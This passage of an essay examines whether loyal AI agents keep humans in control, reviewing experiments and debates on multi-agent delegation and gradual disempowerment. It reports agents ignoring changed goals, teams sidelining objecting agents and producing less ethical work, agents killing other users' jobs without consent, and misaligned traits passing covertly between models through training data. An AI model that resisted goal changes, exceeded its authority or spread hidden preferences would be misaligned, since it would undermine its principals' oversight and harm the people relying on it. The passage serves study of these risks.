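In a harder version, the agent had to cut emissions for 32 steps and then switch to profit. GPT-4o-mini ran the first phase and ten more steps before a newer model took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. Most of the others put each new quarter's money into profitable shares but did not sell the green shares they had inherited. Similarly, a successor at the foundation might choose all its new grants well but keep a ten-year contract with a useless supplier, because the record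 made the contract look like policy.

Another test resembles the trustees' change of mind about malaria and schools. A model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the experimenters changed its instructed goal to lowering emissions. The standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, as version B's AI would. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly did too.

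All the takeovers under pressure began from a single GPT-4o-mini run, which Menon and colleagues continued with ten random variations. A trial in a simulated emergency room, where agents ranked patients, suggested that the effect varies a lot between settings. Some of the drift was misunderstanding, since GPT-5-mini recovered reliably only when told explicitly that it had to reinvest existing holdings too. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are more useful for identifying kinds of failure to look for than for estimating how often current agents fail.

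Training can also carry traits from one AI to another less visibly. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a trait, such as a liking for owls, had it write number sequences, and removed anything that referred to the trait. Another model trained on the numbers also came to prefer owls. Misaligned behaviour also passed between models this way. The effect did not appear when the two models had different base models, the versions from which developers start further training.

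This matters more for successors than for subtasks, because developers often train new models on the output of older ones. If the foundation's AI secretly favoured vaccine research, it might pass this preference to its successor through training data that mentioned neither vaccines nor research. Nobody could correct this by reading the data. Using a different base model for the successor would probably help, but some of what people had learned about the old one would no longer apply.

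### Teams of loyal agents

The compounding model treats ε as a property of an agent or a step, but experiments with teams suggest that much of the loss comes from how the work is divided.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams that ran on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500, but a missed case is fatal. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000. They could not do both, so they had to choose which goal to sacrifice. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, and treating the 27 needed to reach 95% would bring the average cost to $1,445 even if all the others were discharged.

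Each team had a manager that split the job into eight parts and a coder for each part. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the sepsis detection rate of the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's program. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a news recommendation task where the popular articles were mostly misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. So a team's behaviour is hard to predict from how its model acts alone or from how the same team does on another task.

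The main cause in the sepsis task seems to have been diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data and to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to fix it. Across all five models, single agents had an advantage of about 24 points. This fell to about 4 points, and was no longer statistically significant, once Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. The explanation worked less well for the news task, where these behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

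In the foundation's case, one agent might choose the clinics, another negotiate prices and a third schedule deliveries. Each could do its part well while none of them checked whether fewer children were dying. Tomašev and colleagues describe a similar danger using the term "zone of indifference", which comes from the study of human organisations and means the range of instructions a subordinate carries out without thinking critically about them. If every agent in a long chain has a wide zone of indifference, small misunderstandings pass down the chain uncorrected. They want agents to recognise when a permissible request is ambiguous enough to challenge or to refer to a human.

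Adding more checks did not reliably help the teams. Srinivasan and colleagues had separate reviewers, the other coders or the manager approve each part, and also told the reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system. None of this closed the gap, and neither did telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for safety. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, worked much better. The most reliable method was to name a safety lead and also have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. In the repair model, a reviewer who looks at one part of the program adds little to r, because the fault may be visible only in the whole.

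An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that a team can exclude its more scrupulous members. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave teams and single agents business problems based on real cases in which US regulators had accused companies of breaking the law. If some agents refused to work on a proposal, the others stopped emailing them and carried on, and the final proposal was then less likely to be a refusal. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on a seven-point scale of ethical behaviour. The difference was still 2.27 points when Shen and colleagues left out all refusals, so most of it came from what the teams wrote.

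If a network of agents sends its work to whichever agents raise no objections, it selects against those that would have corrected the drift. The compounding model does not account for this selection because it assumes that losses of loyalty happen by chance.

It is less clear that the teams were disloyal. The instructions in the sepsis task contained both goals, and the teams' programs saved money. Srinivasan and colleagues treated the single agent's choice as correct because it shows how a fully informed and aligned agent would weigh the goals, but a principal who cared mostly about costs might have preferred the team's choice. Both studies relied partly on AI models to judge transcripts or proposals, and Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models. Still, the trustees would want to know that splitting a task among nine copies of their AI can change how it weighs their aims, even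 when the aims and the AI stay the same.

### What the remedies preserve

One widely supported remedy is to narrow authority at every step. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes a rule that each delegation must reduce the set of permitted actions, so that no agent further down the chain can do something the original human did not authorise. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) treats each delegation as a contract with conditions, such as expiring after ten seconds or allowing an agent to edit proposals but not budgets. Each time an agent tries to act, the system checks its authority against the whole chain of delegations behind it. This helps with dismissal, because agents at the bottom can lose their authority as soon as the trustees withdraw it at the top.

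Narrow authority limits how much damage an agent can do, but it doesn't make the agent want what the trustees want. Suppose the 625 agents at the bottom of the tree share the $1 billion equally, so that each can spend at most $1.6 million, and may pay only registered clinics. With ε = 0.03 and no repair, about 72 of them will be disloyal and will choose clinics that suit some other aim. On average, they will misdirect $115 million, even though every payment will be within its agent's mandate. The limits are well worth having, because without them one disloyal agent might take everything, but they don't reduce the average amount misdirected.

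Limits on individual agents also don't restrict what the agents can do together. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and named limits on combined actions as one of the main unsolved problems. If every agent in the tree may give up to $1.6 million to the same clinic, that clinic could receive the entire endowment without anyone breaking a rule.

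Limiting the depth of the tree directly limits k. If the foundation's AI appointed 28 agents and each of them appointed 28 more, there would be 812 agents on two levels, about as many as the 780 in the four-level tree. At ε = 0.03, mean loyalty would rise from 89% to 94%. But each agent would have to supervise 28 others instead of five, and would probably do it less well. If this raised ε above roughly 5.6%, the flatter tree would have lower mean loyalty than the deeper one. A depth limit also does nothing about drift within a single long task, and it would be hard to apply to successors, since people will eventually want a better AI.

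Records of who delegated what keep decisions traceable. Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping one record of how authority passed from the human to each agent and another of where the information behind an action came from. If an agent paid a clinic because of a forged email, the first record would show that the agent had the right to pay, and the second that the reason for paying came from an outsider. Real systems often fall well short of this. Otsuka and colleagues report that only about 22% of organisations give agents their own identities, while about 46% run them on shared access keys. They found no standard in use for verifying chains of more than one delegation.

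Even a perfect record shows only what each agent received and passed on. Signatures prove that nobody tampered with an instruction, but *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) points out that they don't prove it still matches the original intent. The purchasing agent could hold a correctly signed order for the cheapest nets. Requirements also disappear when agents summarize long conversations, but according to the same paper, sending the requirements through a separate channel restores them. For instance, every agent at the foundation could receive the trustees' own words along with its task.

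A separate channel comes closest of these measures to preserving intent, because each agent can go back to the source and errors in the instructions need not accumulate. But an agent that has read the trustees' words may still give them too little weight. When Srinivasan and colleagues had the manager write a safety document without naming a safety lead, the document helped only modestly and inconsistently, and did not make the agents more likely to test the program.

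Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points where responsibility should stop spreading down the chain, for actions that nobody can undo, such as a financial trade, a deleted database or an email to an outsider. At the foundation, an agent about to sign a large contract might have to stop until a person or company accepted liability for everything that followed, or until the trustees gave fresh approval. This keeps someone answerable for the result, which tracing requires, and gives that person a reason to check.

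Much depends on how often agents must stop for the trustees' approval. If each of the 625 bottom agents stopped once a week, the trustees would receive about 90 requests a day and might well miss bad ones as often as Claude Code's testers did. If agents stopped only for the largest irreversible payments, two or three times a week in total, the trustees would have time to read what they were approving.

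## Whether loyal agents of competing principals keep humans in control

Trustees with a perfectly loyal AI may still not get what they want, because other people have loyal AI systems too. If every foundation, company and ministry delegated to an AI like the one in version A, all their resources would count as human-controlled, because each principal would direct its own part. The human share would then be 100%, even though people might be unable to control the combined result, such as how fast all the companies grow or how much clean water they leave.

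### Critch's automated companies

Critch's argument with Christiano about degrees of alignment began with a scenario in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which Critch posted in March 2021. In the scenario, technology firms sell software that helps managers make more profitable decisions, and managers find that it can do nearly all their work. Companies that automate less fall behind. The most automated companies trade more and more with each other, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it.

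These companies stop using banks, which are too slow for them, and auditors lose the paper trail. People receive plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to show a court that the companies are doing harm. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies slowly use up things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

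Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and then with banks that automate to keep up, and the ending stays the same. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. An everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead, and anyone who wanders off will probably rejoin, so it can be easier to talk the whole group out of going than just one person.

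Critch defends this scenario with the example of a loyal AI chief executive whose board tells it to stop checking in. Every board wants the other boards to keep holding meetings, but none wants its own company to be the only slow one. Neither the boards nor their AI systems reach a deal, and antitrust law makes one harder to reach by restricting agreements between competitors.

Two foundations could end up in the same position. Suppose they compete for $20 million a year in donations. If both boards meet before every large grant, or if neither does, donors split the money equally between them. If only one board stops meeting, its AI works faster and attracts $16 million, which leaves $4 million for the other. Each board thinks its meetings are worth $3 million a year. The table shows what a board gets, in millions of dollars a year, including the value of any meetings.

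| | The other board meets | The other board stops |
|---|---|---|
| **This board meets** | 13 | 7 |
| **This board stops** | 16 | 10 |

Each board does better by stopping, whatever the other does, so a loyal AI that can't arrange a deal will advise its board to stop. Both boards then get 10 instead of 13.

Each foundation still passes the counterfactual test on its own, because its AI would return to regular meetings if the board insisted. But the two boards together fail it, since both would prefer that everyone kept meeting, yet neither board still does. The boards have lost control over how the two foundations compete, and no AI has gained it. The wishes tally doesn't capture this loss, although it correctly shows that humans direct 100% of the money.

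### Would loyal agents let this happen?

Christiano thought the companies in Critch's scenario must be badly misaligned with their shareholders. He argued that an aligned company would also automate fully, trade with the others and produce as efficiently as it could, so competition explains the high output but not why shareholders would lose the proceeds. He also asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't explain to the board what was happening. If food or oxygen ran short, aligned machines should work as hard to secure them as they do to build factories.

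People have to consume something, which leaves them less to invest. Christiano estimated that if everyone else saves 99% of their income and one person saves 95%, that person's share of the world falls by about half as the economy grows 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the savings rate, the loss is only about 31%, because 10,000^(−0.04/0.99) is roughly 0.69. Christiano thought that keeping people safe and comfortable would take only a small part of such an economy.

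Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long written about AI risk, raised a related objection about governments. The United States, its allies and China account for a large part of the world economy, and they regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. If AI advisers were just honest with their own governments, they would warn the leaders that they were about to die along with everyone else. These governments are few enough to negotiate with one another and rich enough to accept large costs. Shulman concluded that reasonably good alignment with individual principals would remove most of the risk, but he acknowledged that this could change if AI let tiny firms or countries match the great powers.

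Critch answered that the decline could be too gradual to set off such a negotiation. Suppose two rival cultures both want to preserve human values, but a group within one of them comes to care more about efficient business. The group makes its country more productive, and by the time this worries the rival, the group is too powerful for its own leaders to suppress. The rival then lets a similar group grow to keep up. Throughout, the AI systems remain loyal to members of these groups. Critch put the chance that such a race to the bottom would end in human extinction this century at 10% or more, compared with at most about 3% for a takeover by a single power.

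Christiano asked why people who want power for its own sake would outcompete people who want to live well and also invest for the future. Critch replied that the easiest way for others to gain influence is often to copy the power-seekers or invest in them. But as Christiano pointed out, this assumes that the power-seekers are already better at gaining influence, which is what Critch needed to explain.

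Christiano and Shulman seem right that people with loyal agents are unlikely to compete all the way to extinction. Critch's original story describes the companies' true objectives as opaque products of their training, which comes close to saying that they are misaligned. But the objections don't rule out smaller losses like the one in the table, and Christiano agreed that an aligned AI isn't automatically good at bargaining.

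Another participant in the discussion described a larger loss, in which two governments hand military decisions to AI systems that are mostly loyal but bad at bargaining. The systems commit themselves to automatic retaliation and persuade their leaders, in good faith, that this is safe. The commitments then set off a war that moves too fast for anyone to stop. Shulman doubted that leaders would delegate so completely to such incompetent systems, since an AI capable enough to be given the job should also be able to forecast the danger. The participant answered that leaders might not dare to take back command in the middle of a war, even if they could.

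In that war, each government can dismiss its AI, but neither can safely do so alone. Unlike the foundations that had let their staff go, the two governments could take back more control by acting together than separately.

### One agent each, or one for everyone

Loyal agents can also leave a group worse off without any arms race. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a single agent that served all the users with teams in which each user had their own agent. They built 77 scenarios in which users' requests competed for a shared resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. The table gives the results for two Claude models, as a percentage of the best possible outcome. The agents in the teams could message each other.

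| What the users shared | Opus 5, one agent each | Opus 5, shared agent | Sonnet 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, shared agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Queue for merging code | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic calendar | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |

In a fourth setting, a group ordered food or booked a trip together, and one member made a special request, such as only a side dish. The shared agent honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

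The teams failed in several ways. The 4 to 16 researchers had more jobs than their computing budget could run, so somebody had to decide which jobs mattered most. As the teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models killed or shrank other users' jobs without consent about 4 to 7 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually achieved more in total, so a group can get closer to the best outcome while some of its members lose control of their own work.

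In the joint orders, the special request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent had read it in only 47–67% of cases. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. The request was kept in 73% of the Opus 5 runs with this rule, compared with 46% when they reran the orders without it. Clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 clinic teams to 95%, above the shared agent's 84%.

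Much of the gap therefore came from poor coordination that somebody could fix, which supports Christiano and Shulman. But the fixes came from people who could set rules for every agent in the group. Paliskara and colleagues warn that nobody may have this authority in workspaces where different people's agents happen to meet. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of agents that all draw on the same reservoir. Telling one agent to conserve water doesn't help much if the others take what it leaves, so a common authority has to enforce a limit.

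The researchers built these small tasks with the help of language models, and the results are weak evidence about whole economies. But they show that the human share can stay the same even when outcomes differ greatly. The share is 100% whether each user has an agent or all users share one, yet in the computing example the group got less than half as much from separate Opus 5 agents as from a shared one.

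However, a shared agent isn't obviously better for control. No single user directs it, and somebody has to decide how it weighs one user's wishes against another's. If the two foundations gave their $2 billion to one AI, they could easily avoid the race to stop meeting, but if that AI were disloyal, it could take all of the money.

### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence over society without any AI seizing power. In their account, economies and states serve people reasonably well because people control them explicitly, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work and thinking, so they can't neglect human needs too badly. AI that replaces human workers weakens both kinds of influence, and competition pushes organisations to adopt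 it. At first, people might grow richer while their share of influence shrinks.

Loyal AI doesn't prevent this, and in one respect makes it easier. Suppose the foundation's chair wants to pay a friend's company for useless consulting. If the foundation had 200 employees, the accountants might refuse to make the payment, or somebody might tell a newspaper. An AI that faithfully does what the chair wants would do neither. For reasons like this, Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning individual AI systems is not enough.

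In the online exchange about the paper, Greenblatt agreed that institutions work badly in many ways, but asked why this should shift power away from humans. He argued that corruption and poor coordination mostly waste resources or transfer them between people. Krueger, who co-wrote the paper, answered that bureaucracies and automated decision systems do gain power through such failures. He also thought it would be suicidal for an organisation to spend hours or weeks on human deliberation when AI could simulate the same meeting in seconds.

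Greenblatt did not object to AI systems making all the decisions. For him, "the question is who ultimately gets to spend the profits". This test is close to the wishes tally but applies at a later moment. On this view, if the foundation's AI reinvests everything for 30 years without consulting anyone, the trustees control the money as long as they can decide what to do with it in the end.

The word "ultimately" is hard to apply if every foundation that spends money falls behind those that don't, because the trustees may then keep their right to spend the profits but never feel able to use it. Christiano's figures suggest that modest spending would set them back only slightly. If he is wrong, a right that nobody can use without falling behind is weak evidence of control.

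### Two teams in a race

Krueger used a simple model to explain why he expected humans to lose control. Two teams, A and B, each consist of humans and AI systems, with the humans initially in charge. Team A's humans ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B's humans ask for the same thing, on the condition that they are *sure* to stay in charge. Whichever team is more powerful at the end of the week survives. Krueger predicted that Team A would win, but its humans would no longer be in power.

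Greenblatt questioned why only one team should survive, and changed the model. In his version, the teams are two AI companies, A and B, and governments and everyone else do nothing. The people at A want power to go to the AI systems they create. The people at B want to maximise the resources they themselves can expect to control. B is anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, with every gap in that range equally likely.

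If alignment is solved, B's AI can compete exactly as A's does and still let its humans decide how to use the resources in the long run. Keeping the humans alive and in charge takes almost no resources, so B wins nearly half the time.

If alignment isn't solved, B has to stop and work on it. Let d be the delay in months, on top of whatever safety work A does for commercial reasons, and let p be the chance that the delay makes B's AI loyal enough. B still finishes ahead if its original lead was greater than d, which has a probability of (3 − d)/6. The chance that B wins with its humans in control is then

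p × (3 − d)/6

Greenblatt guesses a 50% chance of success after a month's delay, so the result is ½ × 2/6 = 1/6, a third of the original chance.

More of this drop comes from the alignment problem than from the lost month. The month's delay alone would reduce B's chance to 1/3, while the 50% risk of failure alone would reduce it to 1/4. The delay matters less if leads are usually longer. If B's lead could be anything from −12 to +12 months, its chance with both the delay and the risk of failure would be ½ × 11/24, or about 23%.

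Greenblatt thought that if B lost, it would be because it couldn't align its AI in time and because A's people didn't care about keeping control. If they did care, the two companies could in principle agree to slow down together. He therefore did not think a defeat for B would show that people lose power gradually through competition.

Krueger's B also requires certainty, while Greenblatt's B maximises the average amount its humans control. Suppose one plan would certainly leave B's humans in control of $40 billion, and another would give them a 90% chance of controlling $60 billion and a 10% chance of controlling nothing. Greenblatt's B would choose the second plan, because it is worth $54 billion on average, but Krueger's B would have to choose the first. So B can keep up more easily in Greenblatt's version partly because it is allowed to take risks.

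How often B has to give up resources to keep its humans in charge matters even more. If doing so left B with 1% less than A just once, B's share of the two teams' resources would fall from 50% to 49.7%. If B lost another 1% relative to A every week, its share would be 37% after a year and 7% after five. Greenblatt's reply therefore depends on his view that a one-time sacrifice is enough. He admitted that his argument wasn't airtight, since everyone could in principle seek power and end up with almost nothing.

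### Loyalty to a company or a state

An AI's principal may be an institution instead of a person. If the foundation's AI is loyal to a charter whose purpose is to fight malaria, it will keep fighting malaria after the trustees have turned to schools, as in version B. Greenblatt conceded that people would be in trouble if they aligned every AI as well as they could with something like the mission of a non-profit. But he expected the people who run organisations to be too savvy to give away their own power in this way.

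Jan Kulveit, first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, doubted that such people are as independent as Greenblatt assumed. He described chief executives and prime ministers as partly pursuing their own interests but also serving their institution's needs, such as a company's growth or a state's power. In return they receive status, money and some of the institution's power. They mostly make this exchange without noticing, and sincerely believe they are doing what is best.

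An AI loyal to such a leader passes the usual tests. If the chief executive stopped wanting growth, the AI would stop pursuing it. But the shareholders might then replace her with somebody who did want growth, and the AI would follow the new chief executive just as loyally. If every possible holder of the job would soon make the same decisions, those decisions depend very little on what any of them wants, which is an example within a single company of what Critch calls an agent-agnostic process.

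Greenblatt answered that shareholders and voters have authority over these leaders and hold explicit rights. Companies exist to benefit their shareholders, who would not benefit if they ended up dead or powerless. Shareholders can ask AI advisers what a new way of running the company would lead to, and vote against it. He found it hard to believe that very powerful people would never ask.

These rights exist but may achieve less than Greenblatt hoped. A participant in the discussion of Critch's scenario pointed out that companies try to raise the value of their shares, which is different from benefiting their shareholders. A company that poisons a river may raise its share price while harming shareholders who live downstream. One of the paper's authors remarked that he had very little idea what the companies he owned shares in were doing. A critic replied that shareholders still get most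 of the surplus and can spend it as they like.

Good advice from an AI may not be enough to keep people in control either, since an AI that serves one person may also have to obey a developer and a state. Kulveit illustrated this with a joke in which an AI tells its user that people are gradually losing power and that the government needs massive reform. The AI then apologises that it can't help with this, because doing so would be illegal and other AI systems are watching, and offers mental health tips.

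Voters' rights also depend on how easily a government can ignore them. A government that relies on millions of people to pay taxes and staff the police can't easily defy an election, but it could easily do so if loyal AI systems ran the police and produced most of its revenue. Kulveit and colleagues compare this situation to that of rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens.

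An institution's resources should therefore count as human-controlled only if living people can change what its AI pursues and make that change last. A company whose AI is bound by shareholder votes meets this condition, unlike one whose AI follows a charter that nobody can amend. If the officials who command a state's AI police can safely ignore an election, the officials rather than the voters control the state's resources, which still count as human-controlled.

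### How many humans are in control?

Most of Greenblatt's arguments suggest that *some* humans will stay in control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further and argues that the most convincing versions of the danger either rely on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among humans. Loyal AI addresses misalignment but does little to prevent that concentration of power.

Another participant illustrated the concern with two companies that each spend $10,000 a month on workers. One spends half on a human and half on five AI workers, and the other employs ten AI workers. Investors will presumably prefer the second company, so the human loses the job. Greenblatt replied that people can stop working without losing control, since humans can still own both companies. He thought it would be cheap for the owners to keep everyone else alive, because feeding all of humanity costs only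 about 1% of the world's present output. But he didn't expect the typical person to find this reassuring, and the participant suspected that power would end up with one to three people.

The strategy-stealing argument doesn't rule this out, because it protects the human total and not any particular person's part of it. The human share should therefore come with a measure of how widely people hold it. If person i controls a fraction sᵢ of the human-controlled resources, the effective number of controllers is

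1 / Σsᵢ²

This is the number of people with equal holdings who would produce the same degree of concentration. The table gives this number for 1,000 people whose loyal AI agents manage everything. In the last two rows, everyone else shares the remainder equally.

| Who holds what | Human share | Effective number of controllers | Fewest people with a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone holds the same amount | 100% | 1,000 | 501 |
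| One person holds 51% | 100% | 3.8 | 1 |
| One person holds 90% | 100% | 1.2 | 1 |

The last column matters when a majority decides everything. Someone with 51% of a company's shares can win every vote, but a reader who saw only the effective number, 3.8, could wrongly conclude that several people share control. The effective number is more informative for private spending, because the other 999 people can still spend their 49% as they like.

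Control of the foundation could become concentrated in the same way without any change in ownership. Its seven trustees have one vote each, so a decision takes four of them. But if the board tells the AI to treat the chair's summary of each meeting as the board's wishes, the chair alone can redirect the whole billion, and the AI will loyally carry out the order.
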